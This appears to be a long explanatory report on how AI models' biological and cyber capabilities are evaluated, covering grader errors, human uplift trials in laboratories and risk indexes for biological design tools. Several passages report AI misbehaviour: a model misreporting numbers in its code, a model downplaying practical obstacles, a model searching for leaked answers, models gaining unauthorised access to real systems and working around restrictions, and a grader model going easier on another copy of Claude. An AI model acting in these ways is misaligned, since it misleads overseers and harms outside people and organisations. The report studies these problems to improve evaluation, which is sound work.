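Automated graders sometimes reject good answers and accept bad ones. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model designs pieces of DNA, and software checks them against five criteria. Anthropic says the software may reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not work in a living system. Anthropic plans to drop the test from future system cards because it doubts the scores are meaningful.

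A language model that grades another model may be biased. Mythos 5.1 marked bad behaviour slightly more leniently, by 0.1 points out of 10, when told that another copy of Claude was responsible. Human checks help, but people can be fooled too. When an automated grader flagged some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, peralice at first suspected a bug in the grader because the model's explanations seemed so honest. Closer inspection showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its code.

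### Missing practical obstacles

Test designers usually simplify the world and tend to leave out what makes real attacks fail. ExploitGym, another benchmark in Epoch AI's review, asks models to exploit 898 real software flaws, but with standard security protections turned off. AISI's simulated networks have a similar limitation. Quinn, a technology journalist, reported that AISI could not determine from its tests whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

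In biology, the obstacles that tests leave out are mostly physical. Anthropic's science fellows got substantial help from Mythos 5.1 with design work, but graders rated the resulting plans only marginally feasible because of gaps in the laboratory procedures and practical arrangements. Reviewers also found that the model tended to tell users that practical obstacles would not be a problem, and revised this only when challenged. A grader without practical experience might have believed it. Laboratory trials avoid this mistake because a plausible plan gets no credit if the experiment fails.

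### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Both kinds of error affected the debate about Mythos Preview in 2026. Anthropic had announced a leap in the model's ability to find flaws in software and to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a known flaw. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests.

The sceptics were wrong about exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend (with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. The sceptics' mistake was understandable, because some earlier comparisons had used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview and others relied on tests that were already close to saturated.

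The practical gain in finding software flaws was much less clear. No benchmark for this skill still had room for higher scores, so Epoch AI looked at how many serious flaws 21 notable organisations had recorded. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Much of this increase may reflect spending rather than the model's skill. Anthropic had provided up to $100 million of credits to organisations that used the model to secure their software, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

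Tests on curl, a very heavily audited code library, partly separate the effect of the model from the effect of the spending. Curl's maintainers had already searched it with several other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. This suggests that the earlier tools had left little to find, though curl is only one library, and an unusually clean one. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantages in this area were probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. Those advantages could still save defenders a lot of time.

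### What a pass or a fail is worth

NIST's advice to trust a failure on an easy test more than a success follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that a model is dangerous once it has failed:

P(dangerous | fail) = P(fail | dangerous) × P(dangerous) / P(fail)

How much a test result should change an evaluator's belief that a model is dangerous depends on how often dangerous and harmless models each pass. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. The table uses invented pass rates for three tests.

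| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, with good elicitation | 98% | 60% | 1% | 29% |
| Easy, with poor elicitation | 70% | 60% | 16% | 23% |
| Hard | 80% | 5% | 5% | 80% |

If a model fails the easy test, the probability that it is dangerous falls from 20% to about 1% with good elicitation, but only to 16% with poor elicitation, which makes the failure weak evidence of safety. Refusals, sandbagging and too few attempts all weaken a reassuring result in this way.

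Saturation also limits what easy tests can show. Anthropic says in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its capability thresholds, that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily. It adds that the science of evaluation "isn't well-developed enough to provide dispositive answers". The remaining option is a harder test, where a pass is much stronger evidence of capability.

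Harder tests need more people, time and computation. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic paired five biologists with experts in using language models for a 16-hour planning exercise, and independent specialists then graded the plans. Another Anthropic test, on biological design, compares models with 57 skilled people whom a partner company has tested since 2018. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes progressively harder tests that AISI has built since 2023 to keep up with the models. A single attempt at one of AISI's simulated networks can use 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

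### Testing without the live internet

Realistic tests can also harm outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake connected them to the open internet. In AISI's tests of Mythos 5, the internet connection was deliberate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In both sets of tests, the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, which evaluators remove to avoid false negatives. Removing them makes an accidental connection more dangerous.

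In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), Anthropic disclosed further incidents that it considered much less severe. During evaluations and internal use, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data, among other things. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It still suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). AISI also no longer provides internet access by default in its cyber tests.

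Testing a model without internet access is safer but less realistic. People who misuse a model will usually have internet access, and so will the model if it works as their agent. In a closed test, the model can't look up a recent paper or download a missing program, so it may fail at something it could do in practice. Evaluators can supply saved copies of websites, but these go out of date and include only what somebody thought to save. An obviously incomplete internet may also make it easier for a model to recognise that it is being tested.

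Removing live internet access prevents a model from searching for leaked answers, as Opus 4.6 did, but it also makes the test less realistic. The loss of realism is probably small for a question set like the Virology Capabilities Test, whose answers are hard to find online anyway. It is likely larger for long agent tasks, where much of the work is finding things out along the way.

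## Do language models help people carry out biological work?

Human uplift trials measure what people can do with a model's help, unlike question sets and agent tasks, which test the model by itself. In trials on written and computer-based tasks since 2025, models have usually helped people, sometimes a great deal. The only large trial in a physical laboratory, held in mid-2025, found no clear evidence that models help novices finish the work, and researchers disagree about why.

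### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people with similar experience and randomly assign each to one of two groups. The treatment group can use a language model and the internet, while the control group can use only the internet. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from people who don't, for instance by being better with computers. In a large enough trial, it spreads such differences roughly evenly between the groups, so a big gap in results is probably due to the model.

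Participants inevitably know whether they have a chatbot, which may affect how hard they try. A well-run trial hides this information from the people who judge the results. Researchers also choose a primary outcome in advance, such as the share of people who finish a set of tasks, and register it publicly. Otherwise they could try many outcomes and report whichever looked best.

A trial also needs enough people. Its statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If the success rates in the two groups are p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group for 90% power is roughly

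n ≈ 8.6 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 8.6 comes from the choice of 90% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm, in a test that looks only for improvement. Detecting a rise from 20% to 40% takes about 86 people per group. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% takes about 1,200, so small trials can find only large effects.

Participants do harmless stand-in tasks, never actual weapons work. An ethics board reviews the plan beforehand, and participants give informed consent.

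### The first trials, in 2024

Two early trials tested planning on paper. In one, RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest had 36 people plan a hypothetical attack with or without one of two language models. Compared with plans made without a model, scores were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. The models' refusals also hindered the participants.

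OpenAI tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. These differences weren't statistically significant either. Both trials are now mainly of historical interest because the models were much weaker than today's, but OpenAI's results hint that experts gain more than students, which is still worth testing.

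### Active Site's laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 153 novices that the research non-profit Active Site ran in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The study ran for eight weeks, with 39 sessions of four hours each. None of the novices had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science, so they were probably better prepared than a random member of the public.

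Researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. The control group could read online forums but not post questions, and the researchers blocked AI tools on the participants' devices and on the network.

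Participants attempted five tasks. Three formed the core of the trial because together they resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, so they had to work out which procedures to follow and which supplies to request. The trial used a harmless virus, and the researchers kept the tasks biologically separate so that finishing all five didn't amount to completing a real project. An ethics board and a biosafety committee approved the plan.

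Two couriers collected the samples and shuffled those from the two groups together before anyone assessed them. After the trial had ended, the researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production because they had given participants too little of one ingredient to reach the original mark. They still didn't know who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen a mark that favoured either.

The table combines completion rates from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* with more detailed results from Hong and colleagues. A ratio above 1 favours the group with language models.

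| Task | Internet only | Internet and language models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
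| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The primary outcome was completion of all three core tasks. Five people completed them with the internet alone and four with language models. If two more people in the language-model group had completed them, that group would have had more successes.

Some results suggested that language models helped. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of its members reached the step. Its members also succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with language models grew cells successfully, compared with 63% of the others, a statistically significant difference. That comparison is less trustworthy than the main one because it leaves out people who dropped out,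 possibly for different reasons in the two groups.

### Why the result allows both no effect and a large one

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. The formula above gives 72 people per group for those rates, and they recruited slightly more. But the work was much harder than they expected, and only 6.6% of the control group succeeded. At that rate, they would have needed about 350 people per group to detect a doubling of the success rate with 90% power. They estimate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have been a rise from about 7% to 12%.

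To get more out of the data, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It assumes the effects on different tasks are related, so each task gives some information about the others. For a typical task of this kind, the model estimates that people with language models succeed 1.42 times as often as those without them (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

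Suppose that 20% of novices would succeed at some task using only the internet. The rate with a language model would then be

- 0.74 × 20% = 15% at the low end of the interval
- 1.42 × 20% = 28% at the central estimate
- 2.62 × 20% = 52% at the high end.

The low end would mean that models hinder people, perhaps by giving confident but wrong advice, and the high end would mean that they more than double the number of people who succeed. A ratio of 1, meaning no effect, is also well inside the interval. Under the statistical model, the probability of some benefit is 85.5%, but the size of any benefit is very uncertain. The researchers did this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, which makes it weaker evidence than the outcome they registered in advance.

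"No significant difference" therefore doesn't mean that the models were useless, but the trial does count against the very large effects that many people expected. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), to predict the result. The median prediction was that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the group with language models would finish the core tasks. Virologists were furthest off, with median predictions of 30% and 40%.

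### The 2026 reanalysis

In November 2026, SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a closer look at the DNA task, the only one on which the group with language models did worse. The study drew on participants' chats and laboratory notebooks. Before starting work at the bench, participants had to choose the right starting materials from a list, and a suitable method. This planning needed no manual skill.

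Of the 77 people with language models, 60 requested materials. Under the original coding, 56 of them had chosen correctly, but only 12 went on to succeed. These figures suggested that nearly everyone who requested materials had a sound plan and that most of them then failed at the physical work.

But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues recoded each person by what they used in their last attempt. By this measure, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials and another four used the wrong method, which left 29 who could have succeeded.

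| Among the 60 who requested materials | Original coding | Recoding |
|---|---|---|
| Had a workable plan | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate with a workable plan | 12 / 56 = 21% | 12 / 29 = 41% |
| Failed despite a workable plan | 44 | 17 |
| Failed because of the plan | 4 | 31 |

In the original coding, 44 of the 48 people who failed appeared to have failed at the bench, but in the recoding, 31 had a plan that could not have worked. The chats show that the models frequently gave wrong advice.

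The trial's result is unchanged. Twelve of the 77 people with language models completed the task, compared with 14 of the 76 without. The 41% figure covers only people who had language models, so it doesn't measure uplift. Rodriguez and colleagues also present it as an upper estimate, because people with the wrong plan might have failed at the bench anyway.

If better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task. That is roughly 32% of the whole group, compared with 18% of the internet-only group. The true figure would probably have been lower, since people who planned well may also have been better at lab work. According to the reanalysis, 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. A new trial might well find more uplift, but at least 17 people failed despite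 having a workable plan, and better planning advice alone would not have changed that.

### Larger effects at the computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Participants could use several models at once and spend up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

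That figure is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. This is still a large effect, and its whole interval is well above 1.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with language models and 5% without. Expert virologists scored 22% without AI. Novices with language models beat the experts on three of the four question sets that had an expert baseline.

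The study had some weaknesses. Only ten people, none with a scientific background, answered most of the question sets, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people with scientific training and programming skills usually did one longer task each. Some participants found questions from two public tests online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of those tests early.

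On one long virology task, novices with language models scored 53% and those without scored 58%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models made no clear difference because all the novices had been given the key scientific paper. If they are right, much of the uplift on other tasks may come from help with finding the relevant information. A missing section of the instructions and some refusals by the models also complicate the virology result.

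The models often did better alone than with a novice. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with models scored 25%. Most of the novices tried to check the models' advice, but they may have rejected good advice as well as bad. In Active Site's trial, by contrast, the models' advice on the DNA task was often wrong, and beginners had little basis for noticing the errors.

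The two studies used many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so newer models can't explain why one found so much more uplift. The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation. In the computer-based study, a correct answer was enough to succeed, whereas Active Site's participants needed correct answers to many questions in a row and then had to do the biological work.

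Safeguards did little to stop the novices in the computer-based study. About 90% of those with language models gave no sign of having trouble getting past them. Some of these novices may have met refusals without reporting them, but refusals clearly didn't eliminate the uplift.

The UK AI Security Institute has reported some of the most striking results, though in less detail. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), in late 2024 models wrote, for the first time, laboratory protocols that experts judged accurate, and laboratory work has since shown that such protocols are feasible. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* adds that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as they were with only the internet.

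Transformer also reports that in AISI's internal studies, novices with a language model managed difficult work in a physical laboratory. This is consistent with Active Site's results, since some novices succeeded there too. But without a control group's success rate, we can't tell how much the model helped the novices in AISI's studies. AISI says it hopes to publish more of this research.

### Trials with trained biologists

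Anthropic has tested whether language models help trained biologists. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), biologists with PhDs scored 1.97 times as high on a written virus-reconstruction task with the model as with the internet alone. In trials for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), 33 PhD-level biologists averaged 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 without, a statistically significant difference. Even the best plans had flaws that kept graders from judging them fully viable.

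Models can substantially help people who already know a lot. An expert can ask precise questions and is more likely to notice a bad answer, but also has less to learn, and it isn't obvious which matters more. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, experts appeared to gain more, but the differences were too small to be reliable.

All of these trials with experts ended with a written plan. Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of how much language models help trained biologists, or even people with moderate experience, in a physical laboratory. This gap is serious because experts start much closer to being able to do dangerous work, so a modest improvement might matter more for them than a large one would for a beginner.

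Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory. The report concerns ordinary science, so it offers a rough indication but can't replace a randomised comparison on relevant tasks.

Trials with experts are harder to run than trials with students. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published lessons from a researcher who helped run Active Site's trial. Experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define for original research than for an established procedure, and research with possible harmful uses needs closer oversight. METR recommends piloting trials with experts now, before anyone urgently needs the results.

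### Is hands-on skill the barrier?

Before the reanalysis, many people took Active Site's result as evidence that tacit knowledge protects against misuse. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship and includes muscle memory and sense memory, which nobody can get from reading. Critics made much the same point about do-it-yourself biology years before chatbots, saying that people worried too much about access to materials and too little about skill.

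*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, based on the view that untrained people often lack skill more than knowledge. Ten employees with no laboratory experience worked with harmless bacteria. Those with a language model did somewhat better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant with so few people.

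Brent and McKelvey think that people overrate this barrier. They cite the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik, who taught himself chemical work that they judge to be more complex than many laboratory procedures used with viruses. His case shows that a determined person can learn difficult physical work alone, but not how often such people succeed, since those who try and give up rarely leave a record.

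Active Site's trial offers some support to each side. Its researchers expected growing cells to be difficult because scientists traditionally learn sterile technique and how to judge cell health from a mentor, but 55% of the novices who had only the internet succeeded. The DNA task required much more planning and proved far harder, which is some evidence against the view that manual skill is always the main obstacle.

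Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because watching someone do a procedure conveys things that a written explanation can't. Language models can also accept photographs, but 40% of the participants with access to the models never uploaded one. Doing so may not have helped, as participants who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

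Much of the disagreement is about how quickly uplift will grow as models improve. Uplift should rise as models give better advice if novices fail mostly because they plan badly, but more slowly if they fail mostly while doing the lab work, unless models also become good at diagnosing what went wrong. There is some evidence that they are. AISI reported in 2025 that the best models were up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. But those tests measured the advice, and a novice still has to notice the problem, describe it and carry out the fix.

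For this reason, the recoding from 21% to 41% matters more to the argument than to the trial's headline result. It suggests that manual skill was a real obstacle on that task, but a smaller one than it first seemed.

The trial also didn't test whether a novice could obtain a laboratory and materials, because the researchers supplied both. But the participants had only eight weeks, couldn't study at home and weren't allowed to ask anyone for help, limits that a determined attacker might not face.

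### Models that change before the results are out

Four new frontier models came out during Active Site's trial. Participants got access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on their release in August, near the end of the trial. The results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session, and the reanalysis nearly nine months after that. By then, newer models had far outscored o3, one of the models in the trial, on the Virology Capabilities Test.

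Such trials are rare more because of the time and staff they need than because of money. This one took four people more than a year, and good staff are hard to find. According to METR, it cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of building a major set of biology questions. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests that developers can run on every model. Adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap once the participants and laboratory are in place.

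A delay of several months may be acceptable if the developer can still tighten a model's safeguards when the results arrive. It is a much bigger problem for open-weight models, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Participants may also get better at using AI. Those in the 2025 trial varied greatly in how much they used it, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate. An unchanged model could provide more uplift a year later if people had learned to use it well or if someone had built better tools around it.

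The control group's results should stay useful for longer. Before the trial, experts disagreed widely about what novices could do with only the internet, and the trial measured a rate of 6.6% for these three tasks. A new trial with the same tasks and current models could compare its results with that rate, though it would still need its own control group because its participants might differ.

After the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues learned the 2025 results, their median prediction was that 7% of novices with language models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. They also lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They made these forecasts before the reanalysis found that many of the failures began with a bad plan.

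## How are biological design tools assessed?

The Virology Capabilities Test can't assess most biological design tools, because they don't take questions in words. Refusal tests don't work for most of them either, because few can refuse a request, and novices in an uplift trial would struggle to run the software. Researchers have had to find other methods, and they disagree about how much to test the tools directly and how much to rely on published research about them.

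### Why chatbot tests don't transfer

Evaluators can put the same questions to every chatbot, but biological design tools have no common format for inputs and outputs. One takes the shape of a protein and returns sequences that should fold into it, while another takes a mutation and returns a number. In *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, Smith, Rose and colleagues point out that a test for protein design tools would not apply to genome assembly tools, which don't design proteins. They wrote it in 2024 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank.

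The tools also require skilled users. An evaluator has to prepare the data, run the software and judge whether the output makes biological sense, and the expertise needed varies by type of tool. Weak elicitation is therefore an even bigger problem than with chatbots, since a poor result may only mean that the evaluator used the tool badly. Agents that can operate other software, which the Frontier Model Forum describes, may reduce the skill required of evaluators and all other users.

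It is also hard to predict which research group will produce the next tool that needs testing before release, because so many groups work in the field.

Computing power is also a poor guide to which tools are worrying. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³ computing operations. Halstead counted only three publicly known models that appeared to exceed this threshold. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 3 × 10²¹ operations to train, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. If such an important tool can be trained with so little computing power, a threshold low enough to cover every worrying tool would probably cover many harmless ones as well.

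Some assessors have left these tools out. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) excluded biological foundation models, which are trained on large amounts of biological data and can be adapted to many tasks, because no standard benchmarks existed for them. In May 2025, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that nobody outside the developers had yet published a biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures.

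### The case for reading first

Smith and colleagues recommended that governments start with the scientific literature and expert advice, which assessors would use to survey many types of tool and pick out those that look most dangerous. If these sources couldn't settle how dangerous a type was, specialists might probe some of the tools by hand. Their findings could be turned into automated tests for later models, and surprising results on those tests would suggest where to probe next.

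Assessors read about tools before testing them directly, partly because reading is much quicker. If a direct test of one tool took a month of work, testing 1,107 tools would take about 92 years of work. Reading first lets assessors cover more of the field without having to guess at the start which few tools deserve attention.

In 2024 nobody had a good enough threat model to guess which tools posed the most risk. A design tool might help someone create a more dangerous biological agent, while a simulation tool might reduce the number of experiments that person has to run. Which is worse depends on which step is hardest, and that may differ between a state laboratory and a small group with little money. Smith and colleagues expected a broad survey to improve the threat models as well as the choice of tools to assess.

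Their third reason is that a test can itself create hazardous information. A realistic test may require the tool to complete a task that a weapons developer would also face. The evaluators then have a record of how to do it, which somebody could leak or steal. Chatbot testers face this problem too, but a design tool might produce something that no expert knows yet. There are also legal limits. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) expected treaty commitments to constrain direct assessment of some tools for their usefulness in weapons development.

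Smith and colleagues didn't rule out direct tests, but they thought the extra cost and risk would be hard to justify where the literature already gave decision-makers enough information. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on AI regulation in the UK, supported the proposal as a sensible first step for governments, together with voluntary guidelines for developers.

This approach is limited because a review can find only what researchers have studied and published. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed research on both chatbots and biological tools and concluded that the available literature suggested no immediate risk. It also found that the existing studies were at an early stage and often speculative. The second finding makes the first much less reassuring, because thin literature would suggest little risk whether or not the tools were dangerous.

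Reviews also go out of date. In 2025, a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that no AI-enabled biological tool could design a new, working virus from scratch, partly because the necessary training data didn't exist. Chan and colleagues report that researchers have since used genome models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. The researchers started from a known bacteriophage, so this wasn't quite design from scratch. Chan and colleagues also know of no published study in which anyone designed a new human pathogen with AI and showed that it worked. The committee's main reassurance therefore still holds, but by a narrower margin than readers of its report would assume.

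### The Global Risk Index

CLTR and RAND put the literature-based approach into practice in the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which came out in September 2025. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index*, a presentation from RAND Europe, sets out the method in six steps:

1. Define the categories. There are eight, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the automation of experiments.
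2. Search for tools. The team searched the scientific literature, asked experts for suggestions and ran some targeted searches.
3. Make a shortlist. From the tools that might be at the frontier, the team chose 57 with a range of tasks, designs and relevant capabilities.
4. Map the field. This covers when and where developers released the tools, and which stages of a path to harm the tools might affect.
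5. Assess each of the 57 tools for its misuse-relevant capabilities and for its maturity and availability.
6. Combine the assessments into a composite score for each tool.

The published count for the second step is 1,107 tools from 76 countries. Zakaria's presentation a few months later lists 1,131, also from 76 countries, but the difference is too small to affect what follows.

Capability here means what a tool can do that would help someone planning harm. Maturity is roughly how finished and proven the tool is, and availability is how easily an outsider can get it. All three matter because a capable tool that never leaves its developer's servers is a less urgent problem than an equally capable one that anybody can download.

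The way assessors combine scores for capability and availability can change how tools rank. In a hypothetical example, one tool scores 5 for capability and 1 for availability on a scale of 1 to 5, and a second scores 3 for both. If assessors add the scores, the tools tie at 6. If they multiply them, the second tool leads by 9 to 5. Neither method is wrong, but the first tool would become the more worrying one as soon as its developer released it publicly, so a government would want to know the separate scores as well as the combined score.

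The index sorted the 57 tools into three groups:

| Rating | Recommendation | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Take action | 13 | 23% |
| Amber | Consider action, case by case | 15 | 26% |
| Neither | No immediate action | 29 | 51% |

The 13 Red tools came from a sample of 57, about 5% of the 1,107 tools. The team chose these 57 because they were among the most advanced, so the share of Red tools among the other 1,050 is probably much lower than 23%. Applying 23% to all 1,107 would give about 250 Red tools, which is probably far too many, though some of the unrated tools might also deserve a Red rating.

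### What "61.5% fully open" means

The most widely repeated figure from the index is that 61.5% of the most concerning tools are fully open source, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Chan and colleagues both cite it. The decimal place makes it sound like a measurement from a large survey, but it comes from the 13 Red tools:

8 / 13 = 0.615 = 61.5%

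If the developer of one of those eight tools had restricted access to it, the figure would have been 7 of 13, or about 54%.

The figure also can't show that dangerous tools are more likely to be open than other tools. Availability contributes to the rating, so an open tool is more likely to be rated Red than a restricted tool with the same capabilities. Comparing accessibility with capability alone avoids this problem, and Chan and colleagues report that the index showed no correlation between the two, so developers of the more worrying tools didn't seem to be any more careful about access than other developers. Openness is also normal in the field, as 47 of the 57 tools (82.5%) had at least one open-source component.

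The percentage could easily change, but regardless of the exact figure, anyone could already download at least eight tools that a panel of specialists rated as highly concerning.

### Keeping the names secret

CLTR and RAND published the index's method and totals but did not name the tools they rated. Halstead had recommended that governments not publish the results of such assessments at all, because a ranked list of the most dangerous tools would save a malicious reader a lot of work.

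Secrecy makes the ratings hard for outsiders to check or build on. At a weekend research event, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026, *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*) tried to find out which US and UK laws apply to protein engineering tools, the category in which the index recommended the most immediate action. Without the names, they had to assemble a substitute list from a public database. It held 361 protein engineering models, but they could assign only 103 to a country, and some influential tools were missing or filed under another heading. They found no rule in either country that takes effect when a tool produces a design. The existing rules apply later, for example when somebody orders the DNA.

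Their experience also suggests that a government can't rely on public registers to find out what tools exist. The index team searched much more broadly, but would still miss a tool that nobody had written about or mentioned to them.

### The planned observatory and a narrower scoring tool

Almost as many biological tools came out in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined, according to Chan and colleagues. Most of the 57 tools in the index were less than 18 months old when the team did its research. A list of the most advanced tools would probably look quite different now.

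RAND is developing a replacement that it can update continuously. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a system that would eventually search the web for new tools in near real time. A specialised language model would first screen the tools by reading their technical descriptions, and experts would then review those it flagged. The public would see summaries and charts, while trusted government users would get the detailed assessments.

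This should fix the problem of age, but the screening will still depend on what developers choose to write. A language model that screens descriptions will tend to miss a tool whose developers didn't notice or didn't mention that it could be misused. The experts will see every tool the model flags, so they can correct false alarms, but they can catch missed tools only if RAND also has them check a sample of the unflagged ones.

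RAND also plans a calculator that would estimate a model's risk and suggest safeguards, based on the model's characteristics and the developer's release plans. RAND says it would not work as a safety certificate, which is sensible because developers would supply the answers and benefit from a low score. It could still help academic groups that have never considered biosecurity and have no one to ask about it.

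Other organisations track the field in less detail. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, publishes regular reviews of AI and biology. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* reports that the spring 2026 review found "steady, incremental progress" in biological tools since the winter review.

In February 2026, RAND published a second, narrower method, *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design*. While the Global Risk Index rates whole tools, this method assesses the risk of using AI to modify selected capabilities of viruses. Rating uses helps when one tool has both harmless and harmful applications, or when a harmful project would need several tools that each look harmless. It can't replace an inventory of tools, though, because a government that wants to contact developers still needs to know which tools they make.

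### Deciding which capabilities matter

Each of these methods needs a list of AI capabilities to worry about. Pannu and colleagues, most of them at Johns Hopkins University, argue that assessors can base this list on existing rules for biological experiments. Scientists and US officials have spent decades deciding which kinds of experiment need extra review because of their risks. Pannu and colleagues took 13 such categories from US policy and described the AI capabilities that would correspond to each.

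Nine of the categories cover research that someone could directly misuse, such as work that makes a disease more severe. The other four concern pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Pannu and colleagues want evaluators to start with these four, because a toxin or a disease that doesn't spread can do terrible damage but eventually stops, while a contagious disease may keep spreading. They accept that this differs from ordinary laboratory safety, which pays more attention to common, small accidents.

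Pannu and colleagues advise against building tests around lists of named pathogens, though they would still use lists to control who can obtain the organisms. Lists are easy to follow, but modern biotechnology can combine parts of different organisms, so a tool might help someone create a danger that appears on no list. A developer who had checked every name might then overestimate the tool's safety. Asking what a tool can do to any pathogen avoids this problem, but the question is vaguer. They describe their own categories as generic, and someone still has to decide how to measure each capability.

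At the time, only one of the AI capabilities they gave as examples had been fully achieved and confirmed in experiments. They say it would also be very informative to find that most tools have none of these capabilities, because regulators could then leave those tools alone.

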